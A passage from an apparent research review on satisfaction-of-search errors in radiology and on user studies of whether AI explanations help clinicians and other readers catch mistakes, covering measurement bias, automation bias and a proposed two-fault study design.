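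People found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 48.1% of the same faces when there was also an easy one. They searched for an average of 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone, and 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the hard one, not counting the time they took to report the easy face. People who kept searching for longer after finding an easy face tended to show a smaller drop in the share of hard faces they found (correlation −0.32).

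Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version at a conference. They found 68.5% of the hard faces shown alone and 50.0% of those shown with an easy one, and they too stopped searching earlier after finding the easy face.

This is good evidence that early stopping can contribute to the effect. It doesn't show that early stopping is the main cause, because a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the differences between people. The mix of scenes may also have encouraged people to stop early. A hard face was present in only a third of the scenes with an easy face (12 of 36), but in half of those without one (12 of 24). Participants weren't told this, but if they noticed it, it would have been sensible to give up sooner after finding an easy face. A radiologist may face the opposite odds if one injury makes another more likely.

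### How the calculation can create the effect

Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) explain in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* why the most obvious way to measure the effect is unfair. It compares how often a reader finds fault A after first finding fault B with how often she finds A when it is alone.

Suppose that a reader judges 100 AI-written answers, each with two faults, A and B:

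| What the reader found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both, B first | 30 |
| Both, A first | 20 |
| Only B | 30 |
| Only A | 10 |
| Neither | 10 |

She found B first, or found only B, in 60 cases. She also found A in 30 of these, so her rate for A after B is 50%. If she finds A in 60% of answers that contain no other fault, finding B seems to have lowered her rate for A by ten percentage points.

But she also found A in 60 of these 100 answers, so the second fault did not make her less likely to find A. The apparent drop comes from leaving 40 cases out of the calculation. She found A in 30 of them, often before she found B, and A was probably easy to see in those 30. The one-fault figure of 60% still includes such easy cases.

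Becker and colleagues correct for this by working out what the rate would be if finding B had no influence on finding A:

expected rate for A after B = P(A) × q / (P(A) × q + 1 − P(A))

Here, P(A) is the share of cases in which the reader finds A when it is the only fault, and q is the share of cases in which the reader finds B first, out of those in which they find both faults. In the example, P(A) is 0.60 and q is 30/50, also 0.60. The expected rate is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.40), or 0.47. The observed rate of 0.50 is slightly higher, so the example shows no sign of the effect.

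The choice of calculation also makes a large difference with real data. The table shows four analyses of one experiment, in which 30 people looked for dark and light letters. The effect size is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people.

| How often people found the light letter in displays with both, counting only those where they found the dark one | Compared with | Effect size |
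|---|---|---|
| First or second | All displays with only a light letter | 0.93 |
| First | All displays with only a light letter | 1.63 |
| First | Displays with only a light letter and a matching layout | 1.50 |
| First | Becker's expected rate | 0.95 |

Matching the layouts was an earlier attempt to remove the bias, but it barely helped. It assumes that the layout determines how hard a target is to find. To check this, Becker and colleagues identified the layouts where people found the light letter before the dark one when both appeared together, and those where they found the light letter faster than the dark one when each appeared alone. Fewer than half of the first group were also in the second. The same target can be easy one moment and hard the next because a person's attention drifts and their eyes start in different places. The virtual mammogram study also relied on matched images,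 so the drop it reports, from 52% for single lesions to 30% for second ones, is probably too large.

The effect survived the correction in that dataset and also in the forest experiment, where people achieved 46.2% against an expected rate of 55.4%. It disappeared in two of Becker's own experiments, which had 59 students in all. The same problem can occur in radiology. Becker and colleagues quote a study in which the effect was not significant across all cases but became significant when the researchers kept only the 85% in which readers had reported the added abnormality.

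P(A) should come from cases with one fault. The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues takes it from the two-fault cases, which can hide a real effect. With this method, the observed and expected rates are equal by definition if readers always find B and always find it first. The averages from the forest experiment come close to this, because people found 95% of the easy faces. If P(A) is taken from the two-face scenes, the expected rate is about 45%, just below the observed 46%, and the ten-point loss disappears.

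Becker and colleagues also recommend starting with a simpler check that compares how often readers find A in one-fault and two-fault cases, whatever order they find the faults in. It can't produce this bias because it keeps every case where a reader found A. It may understate how much finding B first makes readers miss A, but it directly measures what matters in practice, which is whether people miss A more often when B is there.

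### Checklists and computer marks

Tuddenham suggested that radiologists search in a fixed pattern. Berbaum's group tried checklists. Their first study, *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues), found no benefit, but readers had to turn away from the image to use the list. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) avoided this problem by having 20 radiologists use a spoken checklist on 64 X-rays. Adding a nodule to an X-ray still made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

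A checklist worked better in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, where people looked for several kinds of object at once, some defined only by a category such as fruit. With a checklist that required six separate responses, they missed about 18% of the category targets, compared with 30% or more in the other experiments. The separate responses may have made them check each item properly, but the searches also took much longer.

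Computer marks might be a better remedy, since a reader who doesn't have to hunt for the nodule would have more attention left for everything else. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, with 16 readers and 57 chest X-rays. The marks always pointed to the added nodule and never to anything else. Readers accepted or rejected each mark and then described any other abnormalities.

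The readers reported more of the nodules than those in an earlier study without marks, but the AUC for native abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when the nodule was present. This drop did not differ significantly from the one in the earlier study (p = 0.52). Readers also seemed more reluctant to report native abnormalities than those in the earlier study, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). The researchers suggest that the readers may have searched less for native abnormalities. Because the studies used different groups of readers, the comparison can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

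Real software leaves some abnormalities unmarked, and readers may assume that unmarked areas are normal. In the chest X-ray study *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, the software failed to mark 13 abnormalities, 12 of which were detected by at least one reader. Most were evidently visible, but this doesn't show how many more the readers would have found without the software.

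A mammography study from July 2026 used a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI system missed an abnormality and 14 in which it raised a false alarm, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. When the system missed an abnormality, readers' median sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower than without AI, and they were less likely to look at the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same subject, reports a very small change in gaze on false-alarm cases, where the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without.

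A loss of 32 points is much larger than the drops in Berbaum's experiments, but its cause is *automation bias*, a tendency to go along with a machine, which does not depend on the reader having already found something. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes another example, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

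### Two faults and one explanation

User studies of explanations have mostly asked participants for a single verdict. Lamm and colleagues asked whether an answer was right, and Adebayo and colleagues asked how likely participants were to recommend a model. In either study, a participant who noticed one fault and overlooked another would have scored the same as one who noticed both. To find out whether explanations cause people to overlook faults, researchers need cases with two faults and a separate score for each fault.

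Suppose that a language model summarises patients' records and, as an explanation, highlights the sentence from which it took the dose of a drug. Some summaries give the wrong dose (fault B), and the highlighted sentence exposes the mistake. Some summaries also name the wrong knee (fault A), which the highlight does not reveal. Readers mark every error they find. The table gives invented figures for how many of the wrong knees they catch.

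| | Summary alone | Summary with the dose highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Dose correct | 60% | 52% |
| Dose wrong | 54% | 38% |

The left column is Berbaum's paired comparison, in which a second fault lowers detection by six points. In the top row, where the highlight leads to no fault, it lowers detection by eight points, perhaps because readers assume that it covers everything worth checking. In the bottom row, the highlight lowers detection by 16 points. Eight of those would be expected from the top row, and the other eight arise only when the highlight has led readers to a real mistake. Without the top row, researchers could easily attribute all 16 points to satisfaction of search.

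Ordinary scoring would not detect this. If the highlight raises the share of wrong doses that readers catch from 70% to 95%, readers would flag at least 95% of the summaries with both faults, so sensitivity per case would look excellent. They would also find more faults overall, 1.33 per summary compared with 1.24. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to operate on the wrong knee than to give the wrong dose.

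The study also needs summaries in which the knee is correct, because readers who become reluctant to report a wrong knee should also raise fewer false alarms. Each record then has four versions, since the dose and the knee can each be correct or incorrect. With 80 records, each reader could judge 20 in each version without seeing any record twice, and the researchers would rotate the versions among readers. Separate groups should work with and without highlights, because readers who have seen the highlights may keep checking doses after the highlights are removed.

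Using equal numbers of the four versions has another advantage: finding one mistake gives readers no reason to stop looking for the other, because the knee is wrong in half the summaries with a wrong dose and in half of those with a correct dose. In real use, one mistake may well be a sign of more, and stopping early would then do more damage than in the study.

Researchers should record how long readers keep searching after reporting their first fault, but they shouldn't interrupt the search to ask about it, because such interruptions lowered accuracy in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*. Researchers also need many cases, because the eight-point figure is a difference between two differences. If the four percentages are independent and equally precise, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the difference between two of them.

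The design is harder to apply to faults in the model itself. Researchers could plant two shortcuts in a melanoma model, the ruler and the dark corners, and test whether people who see the ruler in a heatmap go on to discover the corners. But unlike a nodule added to an X-ray, a second shortcut changes the rest of the model. A model that can use rulers may learn to rely less on corners, which would make the corners harder to discover even if seeing the ruler had no effect on the reader. The researchers would have to measure how strongly each model relies on each cue and compare only models that rely on the corners to a similar degree, and each model would count as a single case.

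### How far the comparison with radiology holds

In most of Berbaum's experiments, readers found the nodule themselves, whereas an explanation may point out the first fault for them. If satisfaction of search comes from the effort of recognising the first target, this help should reduce the effect. If it comes from a feeling that the job is done, an explanation could strengthen the effect, because an account of why the model went wrong may seem complete. The closest parallel is the experiment with perfect computer marks, which gives no sign that supplying the first finding solves the problem. But readers may be more inclined to stop after a written explanation than after a mark, because the explanation offers an interpretation as well as a place to look.

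Finding one fault is also sometimes enough, because a person who only has to decide whether to accept an answer can reject it at the first false sentence. Missing the second fault matters when she intends to correct the answer and use the rest, or when an auditor has to list everything wrong with a model. The study's instructions should therefore make clear which task readers have. Radiologists can rarely stop at the first finding, because treating one disease doesn't remove the other.

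Some faults in models are not visible in any single case. A second lesion is in the same X-ray as the first, but a reader may discover that a model relies on dark corners in photographs only by comparing dozens of them. Gaze recordings would do little to show why a reader missed such a fault. Researchers would learn more by recording which other causes the reader considered, and whether she tested any of them after the heatmap highlighted the ruler.

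Researchers should also distinguish satisfaction of search from *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. In the HIVE experiments, people tended to believe a model's output once they had seen an explanation, even when the output was wrong. They accepted an output they should have questioned, without having found a first fault, so the remedy may be different. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, a report on a mammography study with explained AI, suggests that readers first examine the image unaided and record their impression. This might reduce both problems, because readers would search the image before seeing the explanation, but they could still end that search early after finding a fault themselves.

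## Existing studies with clinicians

Adding explanations to AI sometimes improves clinicians' performance, but often doesn't. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse. A count like this gives a study with ten readers the same weight as one with 400. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, rated the risk of bias as low in only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered.

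### Heatmaps for chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran one of the cleanest tests, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They randomly assigned 113 US radiologists to two groups, which judged whether the same 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Both groups saw an AI system's score for each X-ray, from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly none), and one group also saw a heatmap. This design isolates the heatmap's effect and prevents radiologists from applying what they learned from heatmaps when judging X-rays without them.

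The radiologists with heatmaps had an average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without. Both groups caught 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole difference came from specificity, which must have been about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. Radiologists who had only become less willing to report lesions would have missed more of them, so this looks like a real improvement in telling images with lesions from images without.

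| | Score alone | Score with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions caught (7 images) | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Healthy images cleared (43 images) | about 68% | about 77% |
| Correct AI advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The last row is less encouraging, because radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI system's mistakes. The system's published accuracy implies that it missed two lesions and raised three false alarms, so this row is based on only five images and the difference could easily be due to chance. But if heatmaps simply made radiologists agree with the system more often, their scores would still have risen, because the system was right about the other 45 images. A placebo group shown heatmaps from other X-rays could have tested this.

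The analysis allows for variation among radiologists but not among images. Senoner and colleagues calculated one balanced accuracy for each radiologist and used a regression to compare the two groups' scores. The 95% confidence interval, from 1.1 to 8.3 points, therefore applies to other radiologists reading the same 50 X-rays.

Allowing for a different set of X-rays could change the conclusion. Suppose the heatmap's true effect varies from image to image with a standard deviation of s. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the seven images with lesions and the 43 without, so the missing variance is:

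extra variance = ¼ × (s²/7 + s²/43)

If s is 8 percentage points, the standard error of the gain rises from the reported 1.8 points to 2.4. The 4.7-point gain is then slightly less than two standard errors from zero and no longer significant by the usual threshold. An s of 8 points isn't extreme. It would mean that the heatmaps' effect on 95% of healthy X-rays lay between a loss of about 6 points and a gain of about 25. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from having only seven images with lesions, so adding more of them would reduce it much more than recruiting more radiologists would.

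### Explanations of a biased model

Five mistakes are too few to show whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by deliberately including biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read *vignettes*, short case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

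Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see them with image-based explanations. Each clinician judged two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one, according to McKnight's Senior Living.

Jabbour and colleagues report that the clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. The standard model's predictions and explanations together raised it by 4.4 points, but the explanations accounted for only about 1.5 of these, based on the comparison with unexplained AI that Senoner and colleagues cite. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not mitigate the harm. They had hypothesized that explanations would help clinicians partly recover from the biased predictions, according to the trial's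 entry in Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence about the effect of the explanations. The comparison with unaided accuracy is weaker because the baseline used different vignettes, which came first. The experiment also does not show whether the explanations failed to reveal the bias or clinicians saw signs of it without realising what they meant. Asking clinicians what they thought the model was relying on would have helped to distinguish the two. Each clinician also saw only three of the biased model's predictions, and people who use such a model every day might eventually notice a pattern.

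Senoner and colleagues suggest that their gain was larger because their participants didn't see biased explanations, which could reduce trust in the AI. This is plausible, but the tasks differed too. Their radiologists looked for one kind of abnormality in an image. The hospital clinicians had to choose among three diseases and also used other information about the patient, so an explanation of the image covered only part of their decision.

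### Different explanations for the same advice

In an experiment run in 2022, 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was correct for six of each physician's cases and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of two kinds of explanation. *Local* explanations were boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice. *Global* explanations paired a typical X-ray of the suggested disease with a statement that the system had found the patient's X-ray similar to it.

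| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with boxes | Correct diagnoses with typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes clearly improved diagnoses when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference between the groups was small and could easily be due to chance, and both groups misdiagnosed about three-quarters of the time. Physicians with boxes also spent less time considering the advice and agreed with it faster, whether or not it was correct.

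Nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may have helped or the typical examples may have hindered. Radiologists also made both kinds of explanation by hand, so the results apply to well-placed boxes. An automated explanation method might put the box in the wrong place.

The two kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly in how useful physicians found the advice, even though physicians' accuracy differed by more than seven points between them when the advice was correct. The researchers analysed the answers with mixed-effects models, but eight X-rays are a narrow basis for claims about chest X-rays in general.

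The format of a written explanation can also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, who gave physicians a language model's advice on radiology cases in several formats. Physicians performed best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Perhaps they had less to check, because a list includes few of the observations behind its conclusions.

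### Melanoma and brain scans

Some studies have found that explanations improve clinicians' opinions of an AI system more clearly than they improve diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* reports that the main benefit was greater trust and confidence among 116 clinicians, and cites this as a reason to use such systems in future care. This is a weak reason by itself, because a clinician can also become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

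A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, measured performance by having 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 points higher with explained AI than with standard AI. If half the images were melanomas, each correct answer would add 6.25 points to a dermatologist's score, so the gain was less than one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. That could still be valuable across thousands of patients, but with only 16 images, the gain may depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The dermatologists' eyes also paused on more points when a lesion was complex or they disagreed with the AI, which suggests they were working harder on those cases.

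The benefit was smaller still in an experiment in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions, always in the same order. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI system's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though a third look at the scan could also have raised accuracy. However, the fixed order could have hidden a benefit if the neurosurgeons were reluctant to change an answer they had already given twice.

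Without the middle condition, the same experiment would have shown a gain of six points from "explained AI".

### Studies that add the prediction and explanation together

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound*, compared radiologists' judgments with and without help from a model that matches breast lesions to typical benign and malignant ones. Nine radiologists first judged 120 lesions, half of them malignant, unaided. They then saw the model's estimated probability of cancer, the matching examples, and scores for how much each example had contributed, and could change their answers.

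The share of lesions that the radiologists correctly called benign or malignant rose by an average of 5 percentage points. Biopsies had established the truth for every lesion, which is a stronger standard than most studies of explanations use. But the gain could have come from the probability, the examples or looking at the lesion a second time. Yan and colleagues also tested the probability alone, and report that radiologists did better when they had the explanations too. This comparison is the one that tests the explanations, so it should have been the main experiment, with separate groups of readers. Their significance test, McNemar's, treats each pair of before-and-after decisions as independent, so it doesn't show how far the result would hold for other radiologists and lesions.

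In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists judged 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. Practice and memory could explain some of both changes, because the radiologists always saw the heatmaps second. The study also had no condition that showed only the model's verdict. The model was right about 99% of the time, so a radiologist who could guess its verdict from the heatmap would have scored almost as well by copying it.

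The number of images is also misleading. A set of 912 images in this study came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, and all the images from one patient had the same label. A radiologist who recognised a patient's lungs could therefore reuse an earlier answer. The gain is about 29 images per radiologist, which is fewer than the 38 from a single patient, so a radiologist could have produced it by changing her mind about one patient.

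*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang et al., 2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning about a CT scan and drafts a report. Two radiologists each read ten scans. They read each scan unaided, then reviewed it again with the model's output after a short distraction. The average time they reported fell from about 26 minutes to 13, and they rated the model highly for accuracy and usefulness. But they had just studied each scan and could copy the draft report, so the time saved is little evidence of the value of the written reasoning.

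In this part of the work, the radiologists rated statements about the AI, and the researchers did not score their diagnoses. The statement that the AI had avoided biasing them towards wrong conclusions received 4.95 out of 5. People can't reliably judge this, because someone the AI has misled usually doesn't know it. Myronenko and colleagues describe the results as preliminary perceptions and warn about the reading order. A pilot like this is useful before a larger study because it can show whether radiologists find the output readable and are willing to work with it.

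### How clinicians interpret and rate explanations

Clinicians may disagree about what is in the areas a heatmap highlights. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues asked 36 radiologists to describe the highlighted areas in 20 lung CT images. The researchers made the maps by *occlusion*, covering small parts of a scan and measuring how much the model's output changed. The radiologists agreed on the basic label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five of 41 areas.

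The model wrongly classified three of the benign cases as malignant. In these cases, between 19 and 27 of the 36 radiologists called the highlighted area a nodule. They also used some words associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", more often than for the benign cases that the model got right. The maps highlighted spots that also looked suspicious to people, so the radiologists had little reason to reject the model's answer.

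The study is useful evidence of how a heatmap can fail, but it didn't measure whether the maps helped or harmed diagnosis. It had no comparison with unmarked images, so some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the maps. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, which probably made it harder to tell a small nodule from a blood vessel.

Different explanations may also expose different mistakes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied software that judges how far a cancer has spread. Interviews suggested that one kind of explanation helped radiologists check individual lesions but was less useful for checking how the software had combined those lesions into an overall stage.

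Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, compared eight explanation formats with giving no explanation. Their 33 participants were mostly doctors, but 15% were medical students and only 12% specialised in radiology. Participants preferred a box on the image combined with a written report, which they rated 4.18 out of 5 on average for understandability. They rated no explanation 3.24 and a heatmap only 2.73. However, the radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues performed better with heatmaps. The two studies had different participants and systems, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer relying on ratings alone could have discarded a useful explanation.

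Wagner and Schlippe also showed participants one correct and one wrong AI diagnosis in each format. Half the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Even with the format participants liked best, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. The error rates can't show which format is safest, because each format had only two AI diagnoses and some formats may have had harder images than others.

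### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies roughly in order of how directly they measure the effect of an explanation on performance.

| Study | Readers and cases | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 113 radiologists, 50 X-rays | AI score with or without a heatmap, separate groups | +4.7 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 clinicians, six vignettes each with AI | Prediction with or without an explanation, separate groups | About +1.5 points with the standard model, no significant benefit with the biased one |
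| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* | 76 dermatologists, 16 images | Explained or standard AI | +2.8 points |
| Neurosurgeons in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | 35 neurosurgeons, 25 scans | Prediction, then prediction with a heatmap | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Experiment with boxes and typical examples | 220 physicians, eight X-rays | Two kinds of explanation, separate groups | +7.5 points for boxes with correct advice, no clear difference with wrong advice |
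| Yan and colleagues | Nine radiologists, 120 lesions | Unaided, then prediction and explanation together | +5.0 points |
| Nady and colleagues | Three radiologists, 912 images from 24 patients | Unaided, then with a heatmap | +3.2 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | 116 clinicians | Explained or standard AI | Higher trust and confidence |
| Myronenko and colleagues | Two radiologists, ten scans | Unaided, then written reasoning and a draft report | Favourable ratings, half the reported time |
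| Wagner and Schlippe | 33 participants, two AI diagnoses per format | Eight formats and no explanation | Box with report rated highest |
| Gandomkar and colleagues | 36 radiologists, 20 images | None | Agreement on five of 41 areas |

How often the AI was right probably explains much of the variation. An explanation that makes clinicians agree with the AI more often will help if most of its advice is correct. In the experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists with heatmaps were 9.7 points more likely to follow correct advice and 6.9 points less likely to overrule wrong advice. If those figures held at other error rates, the change in the share of images judged correctly would be:

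change in accuracy = 9.7 × share of advice that is right − 6.9 × share that is wrong

This gives a gain of about 8 points when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, as it was in the experiment, but only 1.4 points when it is wrong half the time. A study that includes only correct advice will measure the largest benefit from such an explanation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation in its own study. Its results can't show whether the explanations improved people's judgment or only persuaded them to follow the advice.

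Explanations don't always increase agreement with wrong advice. The 2026 review of 13 performance studies also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust. In a companion experiment by Senoner and colleagues, 48 factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI system's wrong predictions, while those without overruled 86.4%. This may differ from the X-ray result because what a heatmap marks is easier to check on a circuit board. A worker can see whether a component is missing, but a radiologist may not know whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

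Expertise affects how well people can make such checks and how much room they have to improve. In the breast ultrasound study, the three least experienced radiologists gained 7.5 points on average, and the three most experienced gained 2.5. But gains varied widely within each group. The less experienced radiologists gained 3.3, 6.7 and 12.5 points, and the more experienced gained 0, 0 and 7.5, so one senior radiologist gained more than two of the juniors did. The juniors may also have benefited mainly from the model's prediction.

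When the AI's advice was correct in the experiment with boxes and typical examples, radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was low, while other physicians did better with them only if it was high. The researchers had drawn the boxes more precisely for high-confidence advice, so this pattern could reflect the stated confidence, the quality of the boxes or both.

Results also depend on what the comparison group sees. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologists without heatmaps still saw a score from 0 to 100, which roughly indicated how sure the system was. If they had seen only "lesion" or "no lesion", the heatmap might have looked more helpful, because a faint or scattered one could have been a sign that the system was unsure.

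Few of these studies checked whether the content of the explanation mattered. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a 2026 study, included a small test of this kind. For ten cases, clinicians chose an insulin dose unaided, then with the AI system's suggested dose, and then with a scrambled explanation. The researchers had shuffled the patient's characteristics and their supposed contributions to the dose without telling the clinicians. However, they scored the results with a measure that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. Separate scores would show whether the real explanations led to better doses than the scrambled ones or only made clinicians more confident.

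## Existing studies with lay readers and machine-learning practitioners

Outside medicine, researchers can usually recruit as many readers as they can pay for, so many of these studies have hundreds of readers. Some, however, have only a dozen cases, or one or two models. The researchers often know the right answer exactly, because it is a fact they can look up or something the model did.

### Explanations of wrong predictions

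*HIVE*, by Kim, Meister and colleagues, compared four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. Two were heatmaps, and the other two came from models that classify a photograph by matching parts of it to *prototypes*, small patches of the training images. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird or an everyday object with an explanation of the model's prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. Half the predictions were wrong. The researchers hid the name the model had chosen, so people had to rely on the explanation instead of what they knew about birds.

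On average, participants believed 71% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. They therefore caught 40% of the errors, whereas someone who accepted 65% of the predictions at random would have caught 35%. The explanations helped people identify wrong predictions, but only slightly.

Kim and colleagues attribute the 60% to confirmation bias set off by the explanations. But everyone in the studies saw explanations, so the result doesn't show that the explanations caused the belief. People may accept most predictions because they expect computers to be right. The researchers did not include a group without explanations because, with the names hidden, that group would have had nothing to judge. Heatmaps taken from other photographs would have been a better control.

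Another task avoided people's tendency to say yes by showing them four explanations of the same photograph, each for a different answer, and asking them to pick the one for the right answer. With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, they succeeded 71% of the time when the model was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its answer 54% of the time. So the heatmaps gave people some information about the model's answer, but did not show them that it was wrong.

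A typical study covered about 100 images in ten sets, with five people judging each set, according to Kim (2025), in *Advancing Responsible AI with Human-Centered Evaluation*, a dissertation by the first author of the HIVE paper. The significance tests treat the 50 people's scores as independent, although each group of five judged the same images. This probably matters little for the main result. With Grad-CAM, people caught 33% of the wrong bird predictions, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If a fifth of the variation in scores came from the image sets, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and 33% would still be clearly below half.

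The results for prototypes are harder to interpret. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the studies asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid numbers that the models use to reach a prediction. One of these models makes as many as ten decisions in a row, which overwhelmed people in pilots, so participants saw a simplified version and made only the last two decisions. They chose correctly 34% of the time, where chance was again 25%. This low score may reflect the simplified explanation more than the original, although the original would probably have been even harder to follow.

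Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate than one with them.

### Practitioners with heatmaps

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested 42 people with machine-learning experience on two tasks. In one, participants chose which of two models would be better at detecting trains and buses. One model had been trained on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were mislabeled as trains and buses. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a model's answer. They studied 32 examples before each task.

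The researchers randomly assigned people to seven groups of about six. One group saw no heatmaps. The others saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial "oracle" heatmaps, either with the examples only or during the test as well. The researchers designed the oracle heatmaps to reveal the answer. For example, the difference between the two models' oracle heatmaps always showed which model would do better on a photograph.

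| Heatmaps | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps, but the study was too small to show that heatmaps don't help. The published margins of error match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, so they ignore variation between readers and between cases. If people's skill varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two groups of six would have to differ by about 20 points on the first task to reach significance, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. No group's score on that task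 was that far from the score of the group without heatmaps. Participants also chose between only one pair of models, so the results are weak evidence about model selection in general.

Anyone who understood the oracle heatmaps could have answered every question about individual photographs correctly in the first task, but people who had them throughout got only 76% of the questions right. They interpreted the heatmaps in widely different ways. So an explanation can contain the answer and still fail because readers don't know how to use it.

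People also described the models in their own words. Five of the 12 people with oracle heatmaps mentioned that one model mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with one of the six people without heatmaps. But in the blurring task, five of the six people without heatmaps noticed that blurring didn't change the model's answer when the model had seen no train or bus, compared with only three of the 24 people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.002 by Fisher's exact test), although it comes from free-text answers and wasn't the study's main measure. Perhaps people with heatmaps focused on individual photographs and missed a pattern that was visible only across many of them.

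### Answers in text and speech

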